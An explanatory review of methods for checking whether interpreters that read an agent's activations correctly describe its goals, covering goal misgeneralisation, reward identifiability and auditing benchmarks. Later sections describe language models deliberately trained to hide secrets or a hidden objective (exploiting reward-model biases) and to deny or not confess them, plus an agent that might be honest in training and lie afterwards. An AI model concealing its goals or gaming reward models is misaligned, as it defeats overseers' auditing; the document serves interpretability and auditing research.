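# Validating a learned interpreter of an agent's goals against a trusted describer's labels

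## The agent, the interpreter and the describer

A neural network can learn to pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend, and its behaviour in training may not reveal this. Some researchers have therefore begun to train a second model, the interpreter, to describe in plain words the goal of the first model, the agent. Interpreters usually work from the agent's activations, the vectors a network computes internally while it processes an input.

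An interpreter's sentences are fluent even when they are wrong, so researchers usually check them against labels from a describer, a source they trust to know the agent's goal. The share of sentences that match the labels is called the agreement. Agreement is relevant to whether the sentences are true of the agent and whether the interpreter got them from the agent, which is what the researchers want to know, but it doesn't settle either question.

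"Goal" here means what an agent's choices are organised to bring about, including in situations that never came up in training.

### Crystals in a grid

In one example, an agent moves around a grid and picks up red, yellow and green crystals. A program rewards it for one colour and penalises it for the others. Researchers train three agents, each rewarded for a different colour. The program is the describer, and its label for each agent is the rewarded colour. The researchers then put one agent into a new grid, record its activations as it moves, and give these to the interpreter with the question "Which colour is the agent after?" If the interpreter outputs "green" and the label is also "green", the case counts towards agreement.

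The crystal example comes from *A rough idea for solving ELK*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Gato, a DeepMind network that plays games and also writes text. (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) In the post, there is no separate interpreter. The agent itself announces which crystals it will take, and a person who knows which colours give reward presses "yes" or "no". A language model with a full view of the grid later takes over most of the pressing, because people are slow. The person presses "no" when the announced plan would lose reward, so the button tracks something narrower than honesty. In the discussion below the post, its author conceded that the scheme does not stop an agent from telling the truth in training and lying afterwards. If a separate model reads the agent's activations and makes the announcement,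 the agent no longer controls what is announced, but the second network can go wrong in its own ways.

### How an interpreter learns to read activations

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a reason to expect a language model's activations to hold something like a goal. People write text for purposes, so a network predicts the next word better if it infers what sort of author wrote the text. Andreas built a toy case with 10,000 short documents by three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both. He trained a small network on the text without labelling who wrote each document. A linear classifier could then recover the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he fixed the starting state to the average for A-type authors, the network produced A-type propositions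 89% of the time. The second result matters more for an interpreter because it ties the stored information to what the network goes on to do.

The first large set of examples for training an interpreter on such states came from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) in *LatentQA*, which first circulated in 2024. They gave the agent, a language model, an instruction followed by an ordinary request. For example, they told it to be a pirate and then asked what colour the sky is. OpenAI's o1-preview, a separate language model, wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as "What is the model's goal?" with the answer "To sail the Seven Seas." The interpreter started as a copy of the agent. It received the agent's activations together with the question and was trained to produce the written answer. The set has 16,732 examples, of which 4,670 set a goal, 3,359 set a persona and 8,703 put information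 into the prompt for later questions. Many of the goals are minor, such as "Make your next sentence contain alliteration".

If the activations cover the instruction itself, the interpreter can take a shortcut by extracting the word "pirate" directly from them. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes supplied only the activations from the request. These still contain a trace of the instruction, because a language model's attention mechanism carries information from earlier words to later ones.

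*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) kept this design and broadened the training. Its interpreter is a copy of the agent with a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added alongside the original weights, which stay unchanged. Switching the adapter off turns the interpreter back into the agent. One training example follows.

1. The agent processes some text, and the researchers record its activation vectors at chosen tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They take them from a layer a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network.
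2. They write a prompt for the interpreter. It contains the layer number, one placeholder token per recorded vector (a plain question mark) and a question in ordinary language.
3. The interpreter starts on this prompt. After its second layer, the researchers' code adds each recorded vector to the activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The interpreter runs through its remaining layers and produces an answer. The training algorithm adjusts the adapter so that the labelled answer becomes more probable.

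The addition follows a norm-matching rule. Write h for the interpreter's own activation at a placeholder, v for the vector from the agent, and |·| for the length of a vector. The new activation is

h' = h + |h| · v/|v|

Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by |h| gives it the length of the activation already there. If h has length 50 and v has length 400, the code adds a vector of length 50 in v's direction. This scales vectors from any layer to a size the interpreter can handle, but loses anything the agent encodes only in a vector's length. Pan and colleagues overwrote the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting, activations at the placeholders grew during training by a factor of 20 or, one layer further in, 100,000.

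The training data contain one million examples of three kinds. The largest group, with 600,000 examples, needs no describer. The interpreter receives activations from a short stretch of a web page or a chat and has to produce the words just before or just after it. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions made from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 are LatentQA questions about the agent's instructions. If that sample kept LatentQA's original proportions, fewer than 2% of all the examples involve a prompt that sets a goal. To answer a question about crystals, an oracle of this sort has to generalize from training on other subjects, such as film reviews and pirates. Some generalization does occur, since Karvonen and colleagues got useful answers about models that others had fine-tuned to keep a secret.

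Most of an interpreter's skill comes from its training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on questions about short texts, giving each only the activation at a text's last token. On a scale from 0 to 1, an unmodified copy of the agent scored 0.027, an Activation Oracle 0.423 and a LatentQA interpreter 0.475.

Researchers have since changed nearly every part of the recipe. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) objected that LatentQA often asks for details the activations may not retain, which rewards guessing, and that it asks about somebody else's prompt instead of the agent's own reasoning, which is more interesting. They had a language model cut the agent's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the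 first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the interpreter's score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) feeds the interpreter activations from every layer of the agent, and 37.5% of the interpreter's training data is about the user the agent is talking to. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) still uses the original recipe. It asks the interpreter whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use, and presents the two options in both orders in case the interpreter favours whichever comes last.

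Small choices in how an interpreter is used can greatly change its measured accuracy. On one 27-billion-parameter model, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports 41% accuracy with activations from three quarters of the way through the network and 6% with activations from halfway. Someone who tested only the halfway layer would have dismissed a useful interpreter.

These papers use different terms for the same roles. The agent is called the target model, the subject model or the donor model. The interpreter is a "decoder" for Pan and colleagues, an "activation verbaliser" in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and a "reporter" in the ELK literature, for example in *ELK contest submission*. Zhao and colleagues use "interpreter" for a model that answers questions from recovered text without using activations. Labels are commonly called "ground truth",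 but something produced them and may have got them wrong. "Describer" here means any source of labels, whether a program, a training record, a prompt, a person or another model. Pan and colleagues concede that they "have no ground truth for latents" (the activations), and they rely instead on o1-preview's account of an instruction.

### Matching, true, faithful

Suppose again that the interpreter outputs "green" and the label is "green". The report matches the label. It may also be true, meaning that the agent's choices are organised around getting green crystals. And it may have the right cause, meaning that whatever inside the agent sends it towards green also led the interpreter to output "green". A report is faithful if it is true of the agent's goal and given because of the agent's internal state. A report can quite easily have some of these properties without the others.

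An interpreter's report can match the label and still be false. Suppose the green crystals were in the top-right corner of every training grid, and the agent learned to go to that corner. The program rewarded reaching green, so the label is "green", and an interpreter that outputs "green" is marked correct. But if the green crystals were moved to the bottom left, the agent would still go to the top right. The  correct output would have been "the top-right corner", which the check would have counted as an error. Labels taken from prompts have the same weakness, because Pan and colleagues found that a model told to play a role does not always play it. They responded by wording the instructions more forcefully and having a more capable model write some of the dialogues.

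A report can also be true but have the wrong cause. Suppose the researchers ran the yellow agent only in grids with walls and the green agent only in open ones. An agent has to represent walls to steer around them, so its activations encode the grid's layout, and the interpreter learns to answer "yellow" when there are walls. That answer is true for the yellow agent and matches the label, but the interpreter would also answer "yellow" for the green agent in a walled grid. Requiring a report to depend on the activations is therefore too weak a standard. This report depends on the part of them that encodes the layout, and it would be the same if the agent had a different goal or none.

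Experiments with mouse agents in mazes show that probes can find information about a possible goal even in a network that has no goal. In the forum post *High level interpretability*, researchers trained probes, small networks that predict a single fact from another network's activations, to locate a piece of cheese in the maze. In the middle and later layers, the probes did better on an agent that seeks cheese than on one that heads for the top-right corner, which is some evidence that the cheese-seeker keeps the information because it needs it. But the simpler kind of probe also beat chance on an untrained network with random weights, because a network's activations retain some information about the input image even without training. One commenter noted that the raw input always contains at least as much information about the cheese as any activation computed from it.

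Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) simply because it was trained to, without inspecting its own workings. Lindsey says such a description lacks grounding. A grounded description would change accordingly if the model's internal state were different.

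An interpreter's output can also be caused by the right feature of the agent and still be false. For example, the interpreter might swap two words, outputting "red" for every yellow agent and "yellow" for every red one. Measuring agreement with the describer's labels catches this error very well. If the labels are true and there are equal numbers of the three kinds of agent, the score falls to one third.

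Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) measure some of these gaps in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. Their model reports on itself, so agent and interpreter are one network. They trained it to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had random weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. They could then compare the trained-in weights with the weights inferred from the model's choices and the weights the model stated when asked. At an early checkpoint, the choices correlated 0.82 with the trained-in weights, but the stated weights correlated only 0.25 with the choices. At a later checkpoint the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. A describer working from the training record would have been roughly right about this agent at both checkpoints, while the model's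 reports were poor at the first and good at the second. The labels' fit to the agent can therefore differ from the reports' fit, and the two are worth measuring separately wherever the agent's choices allow it.

Papers use "faithful" in different senses, so it helps to check each paper's definition. Atkinson and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the correlation between stated weights and choices, which is closer to what this report calls "true". Like this report, they call the causal part "grounding". *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from outputs, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires intervening on the computation.

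A wrong or empty answer is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what is present in the activations from what the oracle can put into words, so "no sign of a goal" may reflect the interpreter's limits rather than anything about the agent. Zhao and colleagues raise a related problem with every interpreter that answers a question in one step. The same network reads the activations and writes the answer, so a user cannot easily tell what came from the activations and what came from the interpreter's prior knowledge.

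### Labels for training and labels for testing

In the crystal grid, the describer has so far only marked the interpreter's reports. If it also supplies the answers on which the interpreter trains, its wrong label for the corner-seeking agent affects both training and testing. The interpreter learns to report "green" for an agent that heads for the corner, and the describer then marks that report as correct. Testing on new grids and new agents will not reveal the error if the same coincidence holds in all of them. A direct translator, which reports what the agent's state represents, would score worse than a describer imitator, which reports whatever the describer would say.

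If the researchers use the reward program's labels only for testing, an Activation Oracle that has never trained on crystals cannot be copying the program's habits. It might still be inferring its answers from the walls, or guessing what a game of this sort usually rewards. Even so, 60% agreement with the labels, with three colours to choose from, may be better evidence that it reads the agent's goal than 95% agreement from an interpreter trained on those labels.

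Published tests differ in how much they hold back from training. Pan and colleagues tested their interpreter on personas that its training data did not contain, and built a further evaluation set of 500 instructions after removing duplicates. They used the same procedure as for the training data, so the cases in that set are new but come from the same describer. Karvonen and colleagues held back seven entire classification datasets. They also trained only on activations from the original model, so every fine-tuned agent in their tests was new to the interpreter. *Predictive Concept Decoders* goes further and removes the describer from training. An encoder compresses the agent's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder learns to predict the agent's behaviour from that list. Natural language autoencoders also use no labels at first. They learn to write descriptions from which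 a second model can rebuild the activations.

Test labels can shape an interpreter even if no one trains it on them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* chose which layer to read for three of its four oracles by comparing accuracy on the task itself. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question for their secret-keeping tests and picked the better one on a separate set of validation prompts, which is safer. Someone who tries three layers and four wordings on the crystal agents, then publishes the best of the twelve scores, has used the labels to choose the interpreter. They need to test that interpreter again on agents they didn't use to choose it.

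## Choosing a describer and checking that its labels are true

The check fails if the labels are false, no matter how carefully researchers separate training labels from test labels. A describer's label is normally true of something, such as a prompt, a reward program or a training file, but it must be true of the agent for the check to work. Researchers can look for false labels before they run any interpreter, because doing so requires only the agent and its label.

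### The instruction in the prompt

The easiest label to get is the instruction in the agent's prompt, but it describes what someone asked for, which may not be everything the agent pursues. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in a grid. In one version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another version, there were two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games during its original training. "Reach the goal square"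 is therefore a fair but incomplete label for this agent. An interpreter that also mentioned the key would be more accurate but would score no better against that label.

Worked examples in a prompt can make a label based on that prompt less accurate. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a large DeepMind language model, a prompt containing ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they gave Gopher "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt told the model to give the answer once it had all the values. A describer working from the prompt would therefore write "compute the expression, asking only for what is missing", but the behaviour fits "ask at least one question, then compute".

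### The reward function

A reward function's label correctly describes what the training algorithm reinforced, but it can be false of the agent even when the reward function contains no mistake, as with the agent that learned to go to the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal.

The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents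 generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Any describer working from the reward function would have wrongly labelled the agents' goal "get the coin".

"Reach the end wall" also fits this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which favours "move right". But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave estimates that peaked just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions share most of their layers, so an interpreter reading those layers could produce the label "reach the wall", which matches the critic's estimates but not the agent's choices.

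Counting how often the agent gets the coin is a poor way to test the label. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins. A script that only moved right, with some random jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. An agent that they had retrained to seek the coin got it in only 71.70%. So although the trained agent got the coin more than half the time, its score is close to that of a script that ignores the coin. The researchers think the remaining difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

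An agent can also fail at the labelled goal because it has lost the ability to pursue it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected penalties, which it could observe. This showed that the agent had a different goal, roughly "follow the other player". When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. That failure showed only a loss of competence and would be no reason to change the label.

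A describer can't rule out the wrong goal just by finding some training levels where the coin was somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how many such levels are needed to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the substitute goal does badly on the true one. In two of the paper's three grid environments, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had found a large improvement in CoinRun with 2%.

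Suppose the score on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible score, it can stop with an agent that has the wrong goal whenever α is no larger than ε. Methods that keep returning to levels with high regret (the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one) did better. In a maze where the cheese usually sits in one corner, all of these methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1% of levels were distinguishing, although some failed when such levels were rarer. A reward label therefore deserves more trust for an agent trained this way.

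### Fine-tuning records and scripts

A record of fine-tuning accurately describes the training data, but it is false of the model to the extent that the training didn't work. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with a design that Atkinson and colleagues later used, in which a model chooses for 100 invented characters with random preferences. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights behind each character's preferences. They then asked the models for 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained those choices.

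The estimated weights correlated 0.84 with the recorded ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the record was a good but imperfect label. Some of the gap must be noise, since 50 choices don't determine five weights exactly. Plunkett and colleagues think some of it reflects common-sense preferences the models had before fine-tuning, such as a preference for larger flats.

When the fine-tuned models were asked in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute, their answers correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from their choices. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights, so the later answers weren't just guesses about what people usually like. Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

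For that training, Plunkett and colleagues used the recorded weights as the correct answers, but they scored the results against the choices. This is sensible because errors in the record then lower the reports' scores instead of raising them. But a model that had perfectly memorised GPT-4o's record would have scored 0.84, which is higher than 0.74. Plunkett and colleagues concede that the fine-tuning may have taught the models to state the weights without introspecting. Reciting a record can't explain the results of their last experiment, in which the models made choices for 100 new characters with no instilled preferences, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. The same training raised the correlations there from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, though common sense about the characters may have helped.

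A script's goal is whatever the programmer wrote into it, so there is no gap between record and agent. But a script has no activations for an interpreter to read. If researchers train a network to imitate the script, the label is true of the training data but may not be true of the network. Scripts are more useful for testing other describers. Langosco and colleagues used scripted paths through a grid to test a statistical method for judging whether a path is goal-directed. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness to a script that walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to one that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route. Researchers can run the same kind of trial on a person or a model before using them as a describer.

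### An observer of behaviour

A person or model that writes down an agent's goal after watching it produces a label that fits the observed behaviour, but behaviour always fits more than one goal, however long the observer watches. Most of what researchers know about this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer reward functions from behaviour. A language model used as the describer may also share the interpreter's guessing habits, which is a separate problem.

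Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguities from the ones that matter. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, so a label in words loses nothing by ignoring these differences. They also count the constant reward function among the harmless ambiguities, because an agent indifferent to everything could behave in any way, and so no experiment can rule indifference out.

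The ambiguities that matter are between goals that lead to the same behavior in the environments the observer has seen. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever this adds no steps. Moving the walls can settle the question. In one new layout, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y.

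Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue further cases, including one called potential shaping. Let R be the reward for moving from state s to state s′, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and is 0 at the end of the game. Then define

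R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up the discounted rewards of a whole game, the Φ terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so the best policy under R′ is also the best under R. R rewards the agent only for picking up the green crystal. If Φ measures closeness to that crystal, R′ also, roughly, rewards every step towards it and penalises every step away. "Get the green crystal" and "get closer to the green crystal" therefore lead to the same best behaviour in every grid, so no amount of watching can distinguish them.

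Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what the label is for. By Skalse and colleagues' criterion, data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. The ambiguity is harmless if the question is "Which colour is the agent after?", because both reward functions give "green". But behaviour can't show whether the agent values holding the crystal or being near it, so it would be unfair to mark an interpreter on that question.

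Observing an optimal agent in varied environments can reveal much of its reward function. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose where each action leads can find the whole reward function, up to scale and an added constant. Their method offers the agent a choice between staying in a state and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. By contrast, in simulated 10-by-10 grids with a top reward of 10, their best estimate from a single environment was off by more than 5 on at least one square. Under stronger assumptions about how the agent randomises its actions, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts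 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the two must differ enough from each other.

### Agents that may be irrational or mistaken

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent acts well. They divide it into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy π, biases included. The observer sees only π and has to find a pair with p(R) = π. They show that for any reward function whatever, some planner fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Suppose an agent walks to the green crystal in every grid. All of these fit perfectly:

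- a competent planner with a reward for green
- a planner that always picks the worst action, with a penalty for green
- a planner that walks to green regardless, with no reward for anything

More grids won't help, since the three descriptions predict the same moves in all of them. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols, so the second description is about as simple as the first. Descriptions that just store the policy are probably simpler than any realistic account of a person's aims and biases. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add an assumption about the planner or the reward function that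 can't be learned from behaviour.

The possibility that an agent wants the opposite of what it does is less of a worry for checking labels than it sounds. If a goal is what an agent's choices are organised to bring about, then an agent that reliably reaches green has green as its goal. That definition is an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and it favours reading the agent as a competent planner. The definition is less helpful when the agent goes wrong. An agent that walks past a green crystal to a red one may want red, or may have misjudged where the green one was.

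Even a flawless agent with a known goal can surprise an observer. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly what each does for its usual patients. It then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two beliefs about what causes the disease fit all of the earlier data but lead to opposite choices. On a scale where the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0, the AI could believe that the second treatment is anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first and still be consistent with the earlier data. So when an agent makes an unexpected choice in a new environment, the reason may be its beliefs rather than a wrong label for its goal. Bellot and colleagues show that predictions are safer when the new condition was common in the original data,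 which is a reason to build test situations from familiar parts.

Arghal and colleagues tried to tell mistakes from goals by looking inside the agent. They trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, and it got around 70% of the squares right. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a different goal. The figure is probably too high, since some wrong moves would also fit a map with unrelated errors by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the reconstructed grid less well (82.5%) than the real one (about 87%). Altering the activations at a single layer didn't change the moves, so it isn't clear that the model uses this map. A describer who corrects labels in this way also relies on the same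 activations as the interpreter, so both can be wrong in the same cases.

### Checking a label

A label is worth keeping if the agent pursues the labelled goal in situations where other plausible goals would lead to different actions. For example, an agent may have learned in grids where the green crystal was always the nearest one, and the reward program's label is "green".

1. **List the rivals.** The researchers go through the training grids and note whatever was true of the green crystal and of no other. Here the obvious rival is "the nearest crystal". If green had also always been in the same corner, the corner would go on the list.
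2. **Build grids where the rivals disagree.** They put a red crystal 3 steps away and a green one 6 steps away, and vary the directions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of a distinguishing level is too weak for this purpose, because it asks only that some best policy for the rival does badly on the true goal. If red and green are both 4 steps away, an agent after the nearest crystal may still take green by chance. In a good test grid, every best policy for the rival fails the label.
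3. **Check the ability.** They put a single green crystal 6 steps away with nothing else in the grid. An agent that can't reach it there tells them nothing about its goal by failing to reach it elsewhere.
4. **Run scripts beside the agent.** One script heads for green and another for the nearest crystal. Their scores show what each goal would produce, including any lucky pickups.
5. **Keep, relabel or drop.** The researchers fix the cut-off before they see the results, for example 95% of runs in every kind of grid.

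Suppose they run three agents, all trained on the same grids, 200 times in each kind of grid. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the first crystal the agent picks up is green. The numbers are invented.

| Grid | Green script | Nearest script | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green at 6 steps, no others | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Green at 3, red at 6 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
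| Red at 5, green at 6 | 100 | 0 | 98 | 3 | 93 |
| Red at 3, green at 6 | 100 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 55 |

Agent A keeps the label "green". Agent B is competent and almost always takes the nearest crystal, so "green" is false and "the nearest crystal" is a better label. Agent C weighs colour against distance. The researchers can give it a longer label, such as "green, unless another crystal is much closer", if the interpreter's questions allow such an answer. Otherwise they should drop Agent C.

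The researchers need to check Agent B's new label on new grids, because the old runs suggested it. "Nearest" could mean the fewest steps or the shortest straight line, and a wall between the agent and a crystal will distinguish the two. The extra check is worthwhile because if the researchers drop every agent that fails, they validate the interpreter only on agents that learned what their trainers intended, which are the agents that least need an interpreter.

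The procedure's weak point is its list of rivals, because researchers can't test a rival they haven't thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training methods search for levels with high regret without knowing the substitute goal, and researchers could use the same search on a trained agent. They would look for grids where the agent scores far below the best possible score for "green", set aside those where it gets stuck, and watch what it does in the rest. An alternative that takes less work is to keep the walls and the starting position fixed and move one object around. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 positions of the cheese and found that some agents went for it only when it was in part of the maze. For cases where runs are hard to repeat many times, as with human subjects, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses the environments one after another.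 Amin and Singh's version picks the environment that is expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions.

Researchers can train language models to have preferences that often disagree with common sense. Plunkett and colleagues chose weights at random, so a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and common sense and the instilled preference often favoured different flats. Such a check still covers only the kinds of choice it includes. Agent A's label "green" is supported only for red and green crystals up to six steps away, so the interpreter's test cases should come from the same range.

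## Building test agents and deciding what to hold out

A correct label is weak evidence that an interpreter works if the interpreter could have read the label in the agent's input, as with the word "pirate" in Pan and colleagues' prompt. Researchers have therefore built agents whose goals are stored in their weights, or appear in the prompt only in code. They also train these agents not to reveal their goals, because otherwise anyone could learn them by asking.

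### Secret-keeping agents

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned three kinds of agent.

- **Taboo** agents give hints about one word, such as "gold", and never say it. The training data for each agent consisted of 300 conversations in which the word itself never appears, so the model had to infer it from the hints.
- **User Gender** agents answer questions about health, lifestyle and so on as if every user were a woman, or as if every user were a man. They also learned to deny having this information.
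- **Secret Side Constraint** agents receive an ordinary request together with a second instruction, such as "reply in Polish". The second instruction is in Base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The agents learned to follow it without revealing it.

A User Gender agent's secret is a belief about the user, while the other two kinds have secrets that are more like goals. Cywiński and colleagues checked that the training had worked by setting tasks that require the secret. For example, they asked the Taboo agents to give hints about any word they liked, to see whether they would choose their secret word. All three kinds did about as well as the original model with the secret in its prompt.

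Karvonen and colleagues then tried their Activation Oracles on these agents. They told each agent to reveal its secret and gave the oracle the agent's activations from that prompt. Across 20 Taboo agents, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On Secret Side Constraint, the scores were 59% for the oracle and 52% for the best earlier method. On User Gender, the oracle was right 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

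A Taboo word could be almost anything, so 21% is far better than chance. But the score depends heavily on which activations the interpreter gets. An interpreter trained only on Pan and colleagues' data went from 4.4% to 21.6% on Taboo when Karvonen and colleagues gave it the activation from one well-chosen token instead of activations from the whole prompt. That gain is as large as the gap between the oracle and the earlier method. Karvonen and colleagues also revealed to the oracle that there was a secret word by asking, "What is the secret word in this text?" Someone examining an unfamiliar agent wouldn't know to ask that.

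The Secret Side Constraint result has a different weakness: some of the 59% may reflect the agent's input rather than its goal. The original model can already decode some Base64, so its activations may contain the instruction whether or not it intends to follow it. Cywiński and colleagues tested this by having a second model guess the secret with information from the original model's activations instead of the agent's. This information didn't help with Taboo or User Gender, but it helped slightly with Secret Side Constraint.

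### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a more general goal, which is to do whatever reward models score highly. Reward models grade a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this goal. The first stage of training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The biases include favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this.

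The five remaining biases can be used to check the label. If the model also acts on these five, which appeared only in the documents, it has learned something more general than 47 separate biases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an auditor, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, to investigate this agent with various tools. An audit succeeded if it established that the agent was exploiting known errors in reward models. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, could succeed without seeing the agent's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. In a typical success, the auditor got the agent to add chocolate to a recipe, and the autoencoder's description of the activations included "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into simpler features, did not reliably help. It found a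 feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the autoencoder read the goal from the activations. The autoencoder started as a copy of the agent, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. If the activations contained only an odd preference for chocolate, the autoencoder could have filled in the rest from its weights. Starting the autoencoder as a copy of the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a cleaner test. The choice of layer also mattered, since autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

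### Fifty-six agents with different training

Results from a single agent can't show whether an interpreter works on agents trained in different ways. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 agents from one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, by instilling each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some of the behaviours amount to goals, such as making the user emotionally attached or favouring Russia's interests. Others are only habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, and are less useful for testing an interpreter of goals.

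Half of the agents learned their behaviour from 3,000 chats that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents that describe a fictional model behaving that way. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of the agents not to confess. They trained some only to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the rest with KTO, which also uses confessions as examples of what not to write.

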